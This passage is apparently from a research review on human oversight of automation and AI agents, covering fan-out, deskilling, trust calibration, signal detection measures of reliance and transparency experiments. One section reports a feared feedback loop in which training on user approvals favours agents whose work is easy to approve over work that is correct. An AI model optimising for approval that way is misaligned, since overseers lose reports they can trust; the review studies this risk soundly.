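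Lengthening neglect time may not increase fan-out, because an operator who has been away longer may need more time to catch up. Suppose engineers triple neglect time from nine minutes to 27. If interaction time stays at one minute, fan-out rises from 10 to 28. But if the operator needs two extra minutes to understand the situation of an aircraft left unwatched for 27 minutes, interaction time rises to three minutes and fan-out is 27/3 + 1 = 10, the same as before.

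### Experiments on taking over

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this loss directly in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made navigation decisions for a simulated car journey with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. The program's role ranged from none, to offering advice, to acting subject to the participants' approval or veto, to doing everything. Then the program failed, and the participants had to continue without it.

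People who had worked with full automation took longer to make decisions after the failure. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant. The loss was smaller among people who had kept more control. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from making decisions to passively receiving them. If they are right, giving passive operators more to read will not fully solve the problem.

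Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked the systems by degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more of a task or takes over a later stage, such as deciding instead of analysing. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the machine worked properly, but performed worse and understood the situation less well when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

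The damage was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. The search system already chooses actions, because each aircraft proposes where to take a closer look and the operator only approves. If the program ranked the sightings and the operator chose where to send the aircraft, the system would be safer by this measure but would take more of the operator's time.

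Researchers dispute whether the same trade-off affects trained professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not find it among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator. They doubted that results from simple laboratory tasks carry over to such work. Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test because it did not measure routine performance and may have had too few participants to detect an effect. They added that the operators' own ratings supported the trade-off.

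The loss seems well established for people with little training doing simple tasks, but uncertain for experienced crews. People who learned a task that day are a poor guide to licensed crews, who train for failures and often work in teams, both of which could protect them. Still, a study that finds no effect in a small group of experts does not prove that there is none.

Skills can fade even among professionals. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), a study in which 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who land less often and so get less practice, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots.

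The other study looked at colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths that may turn into cancer. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared procedures done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI system that points out growths. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after. Because the researchers observed ordinary practice and did not assign doctors to use AI, a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. If the AI was responsible, doctors became worse at finding growths themselves, a skill they need to check the AI's work.

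### People who oversee AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate programming to an agent write less code, so they get less practice in the skills needed to review the agent's code. Those who use agents from the start may never acquire these skills. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as relying on an agent's plan to predict what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passed the automated tests.

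Mitchell and her co-authors also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents using user signals such as approvals. A tired user may approve anything that comes with a confident summary. If developers count those approvals as successes, training could favour agents whose work is easy to approve over those whose work is correct. Users would then have even less reason to look closely.

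Proposed remedies include having people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, planting known errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention, and requiring people to do some of the work without AI. All of these take time. Working without an agent for half a day each week takes up a tenth of a programmer's five-day week. Supervisors should count that time as part of the cost of delegation, just as airlines budget for simulator training.

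Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts while the person tries to keep up. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, since evaluating an explanation requires the same skills that are fading.

Their paper argues a position and reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence concerns people who use AI for tasks such as writing essays, not people who have supervised agents for months. It also includes developers' accounts of their own difficulties. This evidence makes the argument plausible but does not show how fast the relevant skills fade. It also fits a narrower claim, that people lose skills by not doing the work. If so, an overseer who regularly did some of the work by hand could remain competent.

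### Waiting a minute for an agent

Many agents soon need their users' attention again. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. They could rarely predict how long a task would take. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one stopped a run after noticing the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But watching often felt like a waste of time, and most found the agent's running account of its work hard to follow. Eleven sometimes turned to other work instead, and several said they stayed away longer than they intended.

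The researchers then built Sidecar, a second chat window beside the agent's. It lists decisions the agent made that the user's instructions did not specify, and suggests ideas to explore. Sixteen people made short videos or simple web tools, once with Sidecar and once without. Across 119 waits, the median length was 76 seconds without Sidecar and 72 with it. Without Sidecar, participants spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs, compared with 13% when they had it.

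With Sidecar, participants felt more involved in the agent's work, and six noticed decisions they didn't want before the agent had finished. But their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale. Some of the effort went into thinking about the task, and some into working out how Sidecar's suggestions related to what the agent was doing. The participants all worked at one large technology company and tried Sidecar in a single session, and five mentioned its novelty. Pu and colleagues collected ratings, activity logs and interviews, but did not measure whether the finished work was better.

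These short waits are an exception to Miller's first premise. A user with one agent and a 76-second wait has attention to spare, so reading about the agent's decisions takes little except effort. Reading is harder to fit in when the same person runs several agents. With a neglect time of 76 seconds, and a minute to read each result and write the next instruction, fan-out is only 76/60 + 1, or about 2.3. Reading for another 30 seconds at each turn would lower it to about 1.8, which is too low for even a second agent. Four of the participants said they already run several agents at once.

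## Trust, reliance and the willingness to delegate

Someone who runs four AI agents at once cannot read every decision they make and has to take some of their work on trust. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research from several fields, Lee and See argue that trust guides people when a machine is too complicated to understand fully, and replaces supervision when watching is impractical. But trust only helps if people trust the right machines at the right times.

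Researchers distinguish several things that everyday speech calls "trust". Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, roughly how well it does its job. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is an act. The search operator relies on the image program by leaving the discarded frames unopened. Willingness to delegate is a preference about who should do a task, and people can have this preference about a machine they have never used.

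It is less clear whether a machine must be understandable to count as trustworthy. *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* adopts Thomas Sheridan's list of the properties of a trustworthy machine, which includes understandability along with reliability, usefulness and robustness. Lee and See instead call a machine trustworthy if it performs efficiently and reliably, and "trustable" if people can tell when to trust it. They warn that the two qualities can conflict, because the best-performing algorithms are sometimes extremely hard to understand.

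Suppose one program is right 85 times in 100 and its errors look exactly like its successes. An operator who accepts all its answers makes 85 correct decisions. A simpler program is right only 80 times in 100, but the operator can spot half of its 20 errors without rejecting any correct answers. The operator then makes 90 correct decisions, five more than with the more accurate program.

### Reliance without trust, and trust without reliance

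People sometimes rely on a machine they have little reason to trust. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of trust in a real automation system, cites experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which participants turned to unreliable automatic controls when they could no longer manage the plant by hand, for example during a fault. They only had to believe that the automation would do better than they would. A search operator who doubts the image program but has 4,000 frames to examine in an hour of daylight is in much the same position.

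Trust without reliance is just as common. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it, but don't have time to switch it on or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. The search operator may trust the route planner completely and still steer an aircraft by hand to look behind a wall 30 metres away.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found in a laboratory experiment that people's reported trust in an automated aid was a poor guide to how much they depended on it. Participants identified colours with the aid's help. Its reliability rose from 50% to 100% during the task for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants' dependence on the aid followed its reliability, but their reported trust did not differ between the groups. The trust measure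 may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference.

### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the two ways of relying badly on automation their usual names, misuse for relying on it too much and disuse for neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how it will affect people's performance, a description that fits Boeing's treatment of MCAS well.

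False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and often arise because designers forget how rare their target is. Suppose the search network correctly classifies 98% of frames that show a person and 98% of frames that don't, and that 10 frames out of 10,000 show the walker. The network flags about 10 of those, but also about 200 of the 9,990 empty ones, so only about one flag in 21 is correct. An operator who has dismissed 20 false alarms in a row may well dismiss the walker too, even though the network is as accurate as its test score indicated.

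Lee and See describe the remedy as calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the machine can do. Too much trust tends to lead to misuse, and too little to disuse. Trust also has to vary with the function, the moment and the conditions, because trust that is right on average can still be wrong in particular cases. An operator who always has moderate trust in the image program might trust it too little over open grass and too much in mist.

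Operators need to predict when the machine will fail. Lee and See cite experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant error. They also cite evidence that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand.

Experience alone may not correct badly calibrated trust. An operator who switches a machine off gets little chance to see it improve, while one who trusts it monitors it less and so may miss the faults that ought to lower that trust. Operators who delegate also usually have other tasks to do. In experiments that Lee and See review, people whose only task was to monitor automation caught almost all its failures, but people who had other tasks caught fewer. Experienced pilots showed the same pattern.

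### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting a machine's work when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures this with signal detection theory, which studies how well people tell a signal from noise. Accepting correct advice counts as a hit, and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm.

Take 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right and 25 wrong, and two operators who judge them.

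| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 75 | 70 | 65 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 25 | 5 | 15 |
| Correct decisions | 75 | 80 |
| Hit rate, *H* | 93% | 87% |
| False-alarm rate, *FA* | 80% | 40% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 0.66 | 1.36 |

Accepting every recommendation without checking would also yield 75 correct decisions, so operator A's checking did not improve the total. Operator B accepted fewer correct recommendations than operator A but caught three times as many errors.

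The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. Right ones tend to seem sounder than wrong ones, but the impressions overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Operator A scores 1.50 − 0.84 = 0.66, and operator B scores 1.11 + 0.25 = 1.36. An operator who couldn't tell right from wrong at all would score zero.

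Bias, a separate matter, describes how sound a recommendation has to seem before the operator accepts it. The usual measure is −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)], and a negative value means the operator leans towards acceptance. Both operators lean that way, operator A (−1.17) much more strongly than operator B (−0.43).

On this model, telling operator A to be more suspicious would backfire. If operator A became as cautious as operator B without getting better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, the number of correct decisions would fall from 75 to about 70, because most of the extra rejections would be of right recommendations. Even with the best possible bias, operator A would reach only about 75.5. Operator A lacks a way to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and explanations might or might not provide one.

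The right bias also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats over-reliance as a standard of acceptance that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. Suppose the recommendations are deletions from a company's customer files, and a wrong deletion does five units of harm and a missed deletion does one. Operator A's mistakes then do 105 units of harm and operator B's do 60, while rejecting every recommendation would do 75. In the mountain search, ignoring a real sighting is far worse than a wasted flight. If ignoring one does five units of harm and a wasted flight does one, operator A's mistakes do 45 units and operator B's do 60, because B, though the better judge, rejects too many real sightings. Accepting every recommendation would do only 25.

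Counting acceptances can overstate reliance, since the operator may have reached the same answer alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that agreement with an AI does not show how its advice changed anyone's behaviour. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the person's decisions both before and after the advice. Someone who drops a correct answer for the AI's wrong one has over-relied, and someone who keeps a wrong answer against correct advice has under-relied. This method is more informative, but it requires people to do the task themselves first.

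Researchers can also calculate sensitivity for a person and a machine together. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) notes that operators often rely on alarm systems too little, so the two together detect problems less well than the alarm would alone. One proposed explanation is that people compare their trust in the system with their confidence in themselves and go with whichever is higher. An overconfident operator could then underuse an alarm despite trusting it quite a lot.

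### Do people want interpretability before they delegate?

In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) listed 100 tasks, from reading a child a bedtime story to diagnosing cancer. They surveyed people in the United States and collected about 1,000 responses, each about a single task. Half the surveys asked about doing the task oneself and half about asking someone else, such as an expert, to do it. Participants chose among four arrangements: a person working alone, a person leading with help from AI, AI leading with help from a person, and AI alone.

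They also rated the task on four factors that Lubars and Tan expected to matter: their motivation to do it, its difficulty, its risk, and their trust in the AI. The trust factor combined belief in the AI's ability, belief that it would act in the person's interests, and the need for interpretability.

Participants most often preferred to lead a task with help from AI, and none of the 100 tasks had an average rating that favoured full automation. Belief in the AI's ability correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate, at 0.52 for people's own tasks and 0.59 for tasks they would give to someone else. Belief that the AI would act in their interests came next, at 0.48 and 0.52. The need for interpretability did not correlate significantly with willingness to delegate in either survey.

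For that last result, participants rated how far they agreed that understanding the AI's reasons was important for them to trust it on the task. Their answers measure how much they felt they needed reasons, not how understandable any AI was. People who wanted reasons were about as willing to delegate as people who didn't, but we can't tell from the survey whether giving them reasons would have changed their minds. The need for reasons was most strongly related to risk. The trust result also has a weakness, because people who liked the idea of AI may have rated both its ability and delegation highly.

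A newer survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), covers AI agents that carry out whole tasks. Its participants were 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each judged nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life such as travel, personal finance and mental health, for a total of 2,601 evaluations. Participants wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15.0% of evaluations and none of it in 16.0%. For communication tasks, 25.3% of answers favoured full automation, compared with 10.0% for mental health and emotional support, where 31.8% favoured none.

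Trust was again the strongest predictor. After adjusting for the other factors, Wheeler and colleagues found that each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 of a point more desired automation. People also tended to want more automation if they had used AI for the same task or expected to save money, and less if they feared that life would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no clear difference after adjustment.

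The survey had no direct question about interpretability, but participants who wanted at least some automation described in their own words how the AI should do the task. Of 2,156 usable answers, 3.3% contained a request for transparency, which included sources, reasons or confirmation that an action had happened, and 8.8% contained a request to keep review, approval or the final say. One participant wanted an agent that cancels subscriptions to "show [them] proof that it did", which is a request for evidence of the result rather than an explanation.

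The surveys make it doubtful that most people insist on interpretability before they delegate, but they do not show that people can do without it. Wheeler and colleagues asked how much of a task people would want done if an AI "could do this task for you completely", which removes much of the doubt that an explanation might settle. Nobody in either survey had to spend time reading an explanation or suffer the effects of a mistake. People also cannot ask about something they have never heard of, as 737 MAX pilots could not ask about MCAS.

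Operators may also want information they don't need, since an explanation can reassure them without helping them catch errors. To learn what operators need, researchers have to give them the information and see whether they start to judge more like operator B.

### Assurances

Proof of a cancelled subscription is what engineers call an assurance. Israelsen and Ahmed (2017), in *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right*, define the term as any property or behaviour of an artificial agent that can raise or lower a user's trust. They argue that researchers who work on interpretable, transparent or explainable systems are all trying to help people trust machines appropriately, and that interpretability is only one kind of assurance.

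Israelsen and Ahmed give the example of a robot vehicle that leads a convoy through a road network while trying to avoid a pursuer. The supervisor does not know in detail how the vehicle plans. The vehicle could report its estimated chance of escape, warn that the road sensors have picked up something unexpected, or explain why it turned left. Only the explanation gives the supervisor any insight into the vehicle's reasoning. Israelsen and Ahmed adopt Miller's view that a supervisor who has delegated a task should care less about exactly how the machine does it than about whether it can do it as intended.

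Israelsen and Ahmed sort assurances into seven classes according to how far the machine's own operation depends on them. At one end, the assurance is part of how the machine works. For example, a vehicle that has learned to estimate its risk of collision slows down where the risk is high, and a passenger can see that it is driving cautiously. At the other end, the assurance is an addition that the machine would work equally well without, such as a separate program that explains the image network's flags. They warn designers not to expect these additions to influence people as dependably as built-in assurances.

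The definition is very broad and does not require an assurance to be accurate. Lee and See cite studies in which cool colours and a balanced layout made people trust a computer interface more, although neither has any obvious link to what the system can do. Israelsen and Ahmed therefore want designers to aim for appropriate behaviour rather than trust itself. They cite an experiment in which feedback about a system's performance raised the trust people reported, but people's behaviour did not match their reported trust.

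Signal detection can distinguish useful assurances from merely comforting ones. A pleasant layout makes all recommendations look better, right or wrong, and so changes only the operator's bias. An assurance can improve sensitivity only if it differs between cases where the machine is right and cases where it is wrong. Suppose the program in the earlier example marks 30 of its 100 recommendations as uncertain, including 20 of the 25 wrong ones. An operator who rejects every marked recommendation and accepts the rest makes 85 correct decisions, five more than operator B, without understanding the reason for any recommendation.

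Such marks also take little time to use if they appear only where they matter. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that monitoring a constant stream of confidence estimates can add to an operator's workload, so some researchers now build systems that show them selectively. Even with well-placed marks, the operator would still have to find the five unmarked errors some other way.

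## Experiments on showing operators the reasons

Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have run a series of experiments on whether people judge a program's advice better when they can see how the program reached it. Participants choose which uncrewed vehicle to send on each mission, with help from a program that sometimes recommends the wrong one. As in the mountain search, the vehicles steer themselves and the person makes the decision.

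### The vehicle task

On each mission, the screen shows a map with a search area and two vehicles, which may travel by air, land or water. The participant must send the better one, judged by how soon it would arrive, how easily outsiders could detect it and how much fuel it would burn. Lower numbers are better on all three measures, and percentages show how much each measure counts on that mission. Four symbols on the map stand for conditions such as rain or traffic. Each raises or lowers one of the numbers, but only if it lies on a vehicle's path.

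Suppose arrival time counts for 80% and the other two measures for 10% each. Vehicle 1 would take 20 minutes and vehicle 2 would take 26, but a rain symbol on vehicle 1's path adds ten minutes, so the participant should send vehicle 2. A program called the Recommender makes the same calculation and proposes one vehicle as Plan A, but it can miss a symbol or use the wrong number. If it missed the rain, it would propose vehicle 1, and the participant would have to choose Plan B, vehicle 2, instead.

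With low transparency, the participant sees only how heavily the Recommender weighted each measure. With high transparency, the participant also sees which vehicle it rated better on each measure and bar charts of its calculations. A symbol above a bar marks a condition, such as rain, that the Recommender took into account, and a number shows how much it added or subtracted for that condition. In the example, the chart would put vehicle 1 at 20 minutes with no rain symbol above the bar, so anyone who compared the chart with the map could see the mistake.

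In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave this task to 131 students. Each student completed 200 missions, half with each display, and had up to 25 seconds per mission. The Recommender was right 75% of the time. In a tenth of the missions where it was right, it had made a harmless mistake in its calculations, so students could not simply reject its advice whenever they saw an error.

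The table gives each effect size as partial eta squared. This is the share of variation in people's scores associated with the change of display, after setting aside variation from other known influences. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large.

| Outcome | Effect of high transparency | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (hit rate) | More | 0.34 |
| Wrong advice rejected | No significant change | – |
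| Sensitivity | Higher | 0.16 |
| Bias towards agreeing | Stronger | 0.18 |
| Time to a correct decision | Shorter | 0.09 |
| Perceived workload | Lower | 0.07 |
| Trust | Higher | 0.05 |
| Perceived usability | Higher | 0.05 |

The students had more to look at and still decided faster, probably because the charts showed the results of arithmetic they would otherwise have done in their heads. Miller's warning that reasons take time to read therefore does not apply to every display. But the students had no other task, and they became more accurate by accepting more of the right advice, while catching no more of the Recommender's mistakes than before.

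This limits the display's value when some mistakes do more harm than others. Operator B in the earlier example accepted 65 of 75 correct recommendations and 10 of 25 wrong ones. Suppose that with a new display, Operator B accepted 70 of the correct recommendations and still accepted 10 of the wrong ones. Operator B's mistakes would fall by a quarter, from 20 to 15. But if accepting a wrong recommendation does five units of harm and rejecting a correct one does one, the total harm would fall only from 60 to 55.

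*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six other experiments with the task and found the same pattern. High transparency made people faster and more accurate overall and lowered their perceived workload, but it did not help them reject wrong advice and made them more inclined to agree with the advice. Tatasciore and colleagues report a worse result from *Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), in which people with more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling right advice from wrong.

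### When the advice is usually right

People tend to delegate to machines that are usually right, so it matters whether a display still helps when mistakes are rare. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested this with 193 people in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. The Recommender was 65% reliable for half of them and 90% reliable for the rest. A medium-transparency display showed only its final scores, while a high-transparency display also showed how it had calculated them. Participants had to choose a vehicle and say whether the Recommender's information was accurate. They got credit for accepting correct advice only if they also judged the information correctly.

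People with the medium display used correct advice less when it came from the less reliable program. With the high display, this difference disappeared. Showing the calculation apparently let people judge each recommendation on its merits instead of rejecting good advice because of the program's poor record. People with the high display also made correct decisions faster, in 13.5 seconds on average, compared with 18.0 seconds for people with the medium display.

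People with the high display still trusted the more reliable program too much. They rejected 76% of the wrong advice from the less reliable program but only 65% from the more reliable one. People with the medium display rejected 67% of the more reliable program's wrong advice, so seeing the calculation made almost no difference for that program. The evidence for the drop from 76% to 65% is fairly weak, because it comes from a single planned comparison and the overall test found no significant effect of reliability on rejections.

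Still, such a drop would make sense. If checking a recommendation takes ten seconds and 35% of recommendations are faulty, finding a fault takes about 29 seconds on average. If only 10% are faulty, it takes 100 seconds. People therefore gain less from reading the reasons when the program is more accurate, even if the reasons are on the screen and easy to follow.

The recommendation itself may also discourage checking. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students the same task with and without a recommended vehicle. Some students saw no extra information, some saw the final scores and some saw the full calculation. Without a recommendation, students who had extra information were slightly better at judging whether it was accurate (94% compared with 93%). But the extra information made students' choice of vehicle more accurate only when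 it came with a recommendation.

Removing the recommendation is therefore a poor remedy, at least for this task. Students chose the right vehicle 89% of the time with a recommendation and 85% without one. How the researchers presented the information mattered more. Students who saw only the final scores took 19.9 seconds to reach a correct decision, while those who saw the full calculation took 15.7. A person can check a calculation laid out in symbols by comparing it with the map item by item, but has to redo the sum to check a final score.

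### Choosing when to look

If people skim information that is always there, they might read it more carefully when they have asked for it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this in two new experiments, with 73 and 88 students. In one part of each experiment, students could choose high or low transparency for each mission, and they needed only one click to get the extra information. The Recommender was right 80% of the time.

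Students asked for it on 39% of missions in one experiment and 43% in the other. Of the 161 students across both, 33 never asked. In the experiment that measured difficulty, students asked more often when a mission looked hard, but only slightly more often when a wrong choice would cost them more money (40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones). Students decided no more accurately when they could choose than when they had a fixed display of either kind.

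The second experiment also suggests that people need practice before such displays help them. Each student worked through three blocks of 50 missions. In the first block, students with the high-transparency display were no better at telling right advice from wrong than students with the low-transparency display. By the last block, they were better by 0.60 standard deviations. An operator who first opens this kind of explanation in an emergency may get little from it.

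### Explaining the program beforehand

Operators can also learn about a program before they start a task, which takes no time during the task itself. Miller's case for this displaced transparency relied on human teams, but Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) provide some evidence from a machine in *Transparent systems, opaque results*. In their simulation, students steered a ship away from an approaching one while a program advised them which way to turn. The program was right on 28 of the 32 occasions when it mattered. The students had learned the normal rule of turning right and passing behind the other ship.

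In an earlier study, students often refused the program's advice to turn left against the rule. Pharmer and colleagues changed the program to take the rule into account and told students beforehand that it did. Students then followed correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, up from 48% in the earlier study. They followed wrong advice 68% of the time, down from 85%.

An operator would want both of these changes, and few of the other experiments in this section produced both. But the researchers compared two groups of students using different versions of the program, and each student received wrong advice only four times. The improvement could have come from the new program, the explanation or both. Even so, one sentence about what a program takes into account is easy to add, and it can answer an operator's most likely objection, which in this case was that the program had left out the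 rules.

### Confidence labels

A program can also display how likely its advice is to be right without giving reasons. In the 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues showed 67 of the 131 students a label on each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant a 90% chance of being right and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. When the label was "somewhat confident", students rejected more wrong advice, but they also rejected more right advice and took longer. Whichever display they had, students with labels did no better overall than students without them.

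In 100 missions, 50 recommendations were labeled "highly confident", of which 45 were right, and 50 were labeled "somewhat confident", of which 30 were right. A student who accepted every recommendation would be correct 75 times. A student who rejected only the "somewhat confident" ones would be correct 65 times, because most of those were right too. Students could use the label to decide which recommendations to check more closely, but not whether to accept them, and the closer checks did not help enough.

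Marking recommendations as uncertain worked in the earlier example because most of the marked ones were wrong. In an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), *Supporting trust calibration and the effective use of decision aids*, pilots had to deal with ice on an aircraft with advice from a program. Pilots who saw the program's current confidence were less likely to follow its wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Here too, most low-confidence advice was wrong. It was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it, and some reported doing so.

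Labels can also be useful when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. With the same five-to-one ratio of harm as before, accepting everything in the 100 missions with labels would do 125 units of harm, rejecting everything would do 75, and accepting only the "highly confident" recommendations would do 55. Using the labels this way would reduce harm by more than a quarter compared with rejecting everything, the next best simple rule, even though the labels could not by themselves raise the number of correct decisions.

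Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from confidence percentages in a second experiment, with 56 students. Students who saw the percentages followed 75.3% of the program's advice to turn and the others followed 72.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The program was right about 59% of the time on the hardest problems and always right on the easiest, but the percentages it showed ranged only from 65% to 80%, so students could hardly tell from them when to step in.

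Busy operators might gain more, because a label that shows what to check first is more useful to someone who has no time to check everything. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that graded alarms, which distinguish a possible problem from a likely one, have helped people who were doing another task at the same time.

### When the automation carries out the procedure

In the vehicle task, nothing happens until the participant has chosen. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) comes closer to delegation, with three experiments with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant.

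In two of the experiments, the automation worked on individual parts of the plant and included controllers and interlocks, which block unsafe actions. Improved displays showed the automation's activity beside the equipment it affected, and some crews also heard spoken messages about it. According to *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, the crews responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations in the plant, achieved more of their goals and found the task less complex. In one of the two experiments, operators also reported understanding the situation better when the spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

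In the remaining experiment, the automation started the plant from cold by itself while the crew watched, ready to step in. Some crews had extra displays that listed the current step, the actions to come, past activity and any alerts. The others had to work out what the automation was doing from the plant's own readings. The extra displays did not help crews achieve their goals, lower their workload or improve their understanding. Crews who had them noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked its systems less often.

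Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews may not have been able to follow the plant and the automation at the same time, and that the separate displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant. An operator can take in a valve and information about its controller at a glance when the two appear side by side, but an automated procedure is a second thing to watch.

This result matters most for delegation, because delegating usually means handing over a whole sequence of actions. Someone who asks an AI agent to clean up customer files is in much the same position as the crew, with the files in place of the plant and the agent's running account of its work in place of the extra display. The user could read the account attentively and still miss that half the phone numbers have disappeared from the files.

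Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should not assume the benefits carry over to automation that acts as an agent. The experiments differed both in how much the automation did and in where its information appeared. If the placement caused the trouble, designers could fix it by marking the agent's actions directly on the files. If the trouble came from having to watch both the agent and the work, a better layout would help only a little.

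### The pattern across tasks

The 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed fall into three groups according to what people had to do.

| Participants' task | Experiments | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject proposals | 6 | Mostly better decisions with no extra workload; mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise and step in when needed | 5 | Mostly better performance and understanding, except with the automated plant procedure |
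| Monitor only | 6 | Unclear; only one experiment measured performance, and it found no benefit |

There is less evidence about roles in which the person does less. This is partly unavoidable, since someone who only watches produces little for researchers to score. The favourable overall trend therefore comes mainly from people who were making decisions or standing ready to take over. Twelve of the experiments used students or other people without relevant expertise, and the number of participants ranged from 10 to 176.

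Sargent and colleagues (2023) later pooled results and also found benefits from transparency, according to a summary by Pharmer and colleagues. With more transparency, people and automation together became much more accurate and somewhat faster. People also depended on the automation more, which helps only when the automation is reliable.

Professionals seem to benefit too. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 ship navigators on 16 traffic situations in which an automatic system planned how to avoid collisions and running aground. More transparent displays improved the navigators' understanding without adding to their workload, and helped them follow the system's reasoning even in complicated traffic. But when a display included the reasoning, they took longer to grasp what the system had decided and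 was about to do.

That delay probably doesn't matter for a ship with twenty minutes to spare, but it might for one with only two. The navigators only interpreted the displays, so the experiment does not show whether they would have caught a bad plan or stopped it in time.

### Explanations of learned models

Researchers wrote the Recommender's calculations themselves, so they could make its charts reproduce each mistake exactly. If the program missed the rain, the chart had no rain symbol. When a neural network's explanation is calculated separately from its output, the explanation may not show the mistake.

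Seeing exactly how a model works can make people worse at catching its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight features, such as the number of bathrooms. Some saw how the model weighted each feature, while others saw only its prediction. Participants who saw the two-feature model's weights were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. Participants who saw a model's weights were also worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

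*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested explanations of single answers. People judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered law school entrance test questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) summarizes the study as showing that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether or not it was correct. In signal detection terms, the explanations changed people's bias but not their sensitivity.

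An explanation of this kind typically highlights the words that count towards the AI's answer. If a review says "I expected a wonderful evening and got a cold dinner", an AI that wrongly calls it positive could highlight "wonderful". That word is real evidence of a positive review, so highlighting it makes the wrong answer look better supported than it is.

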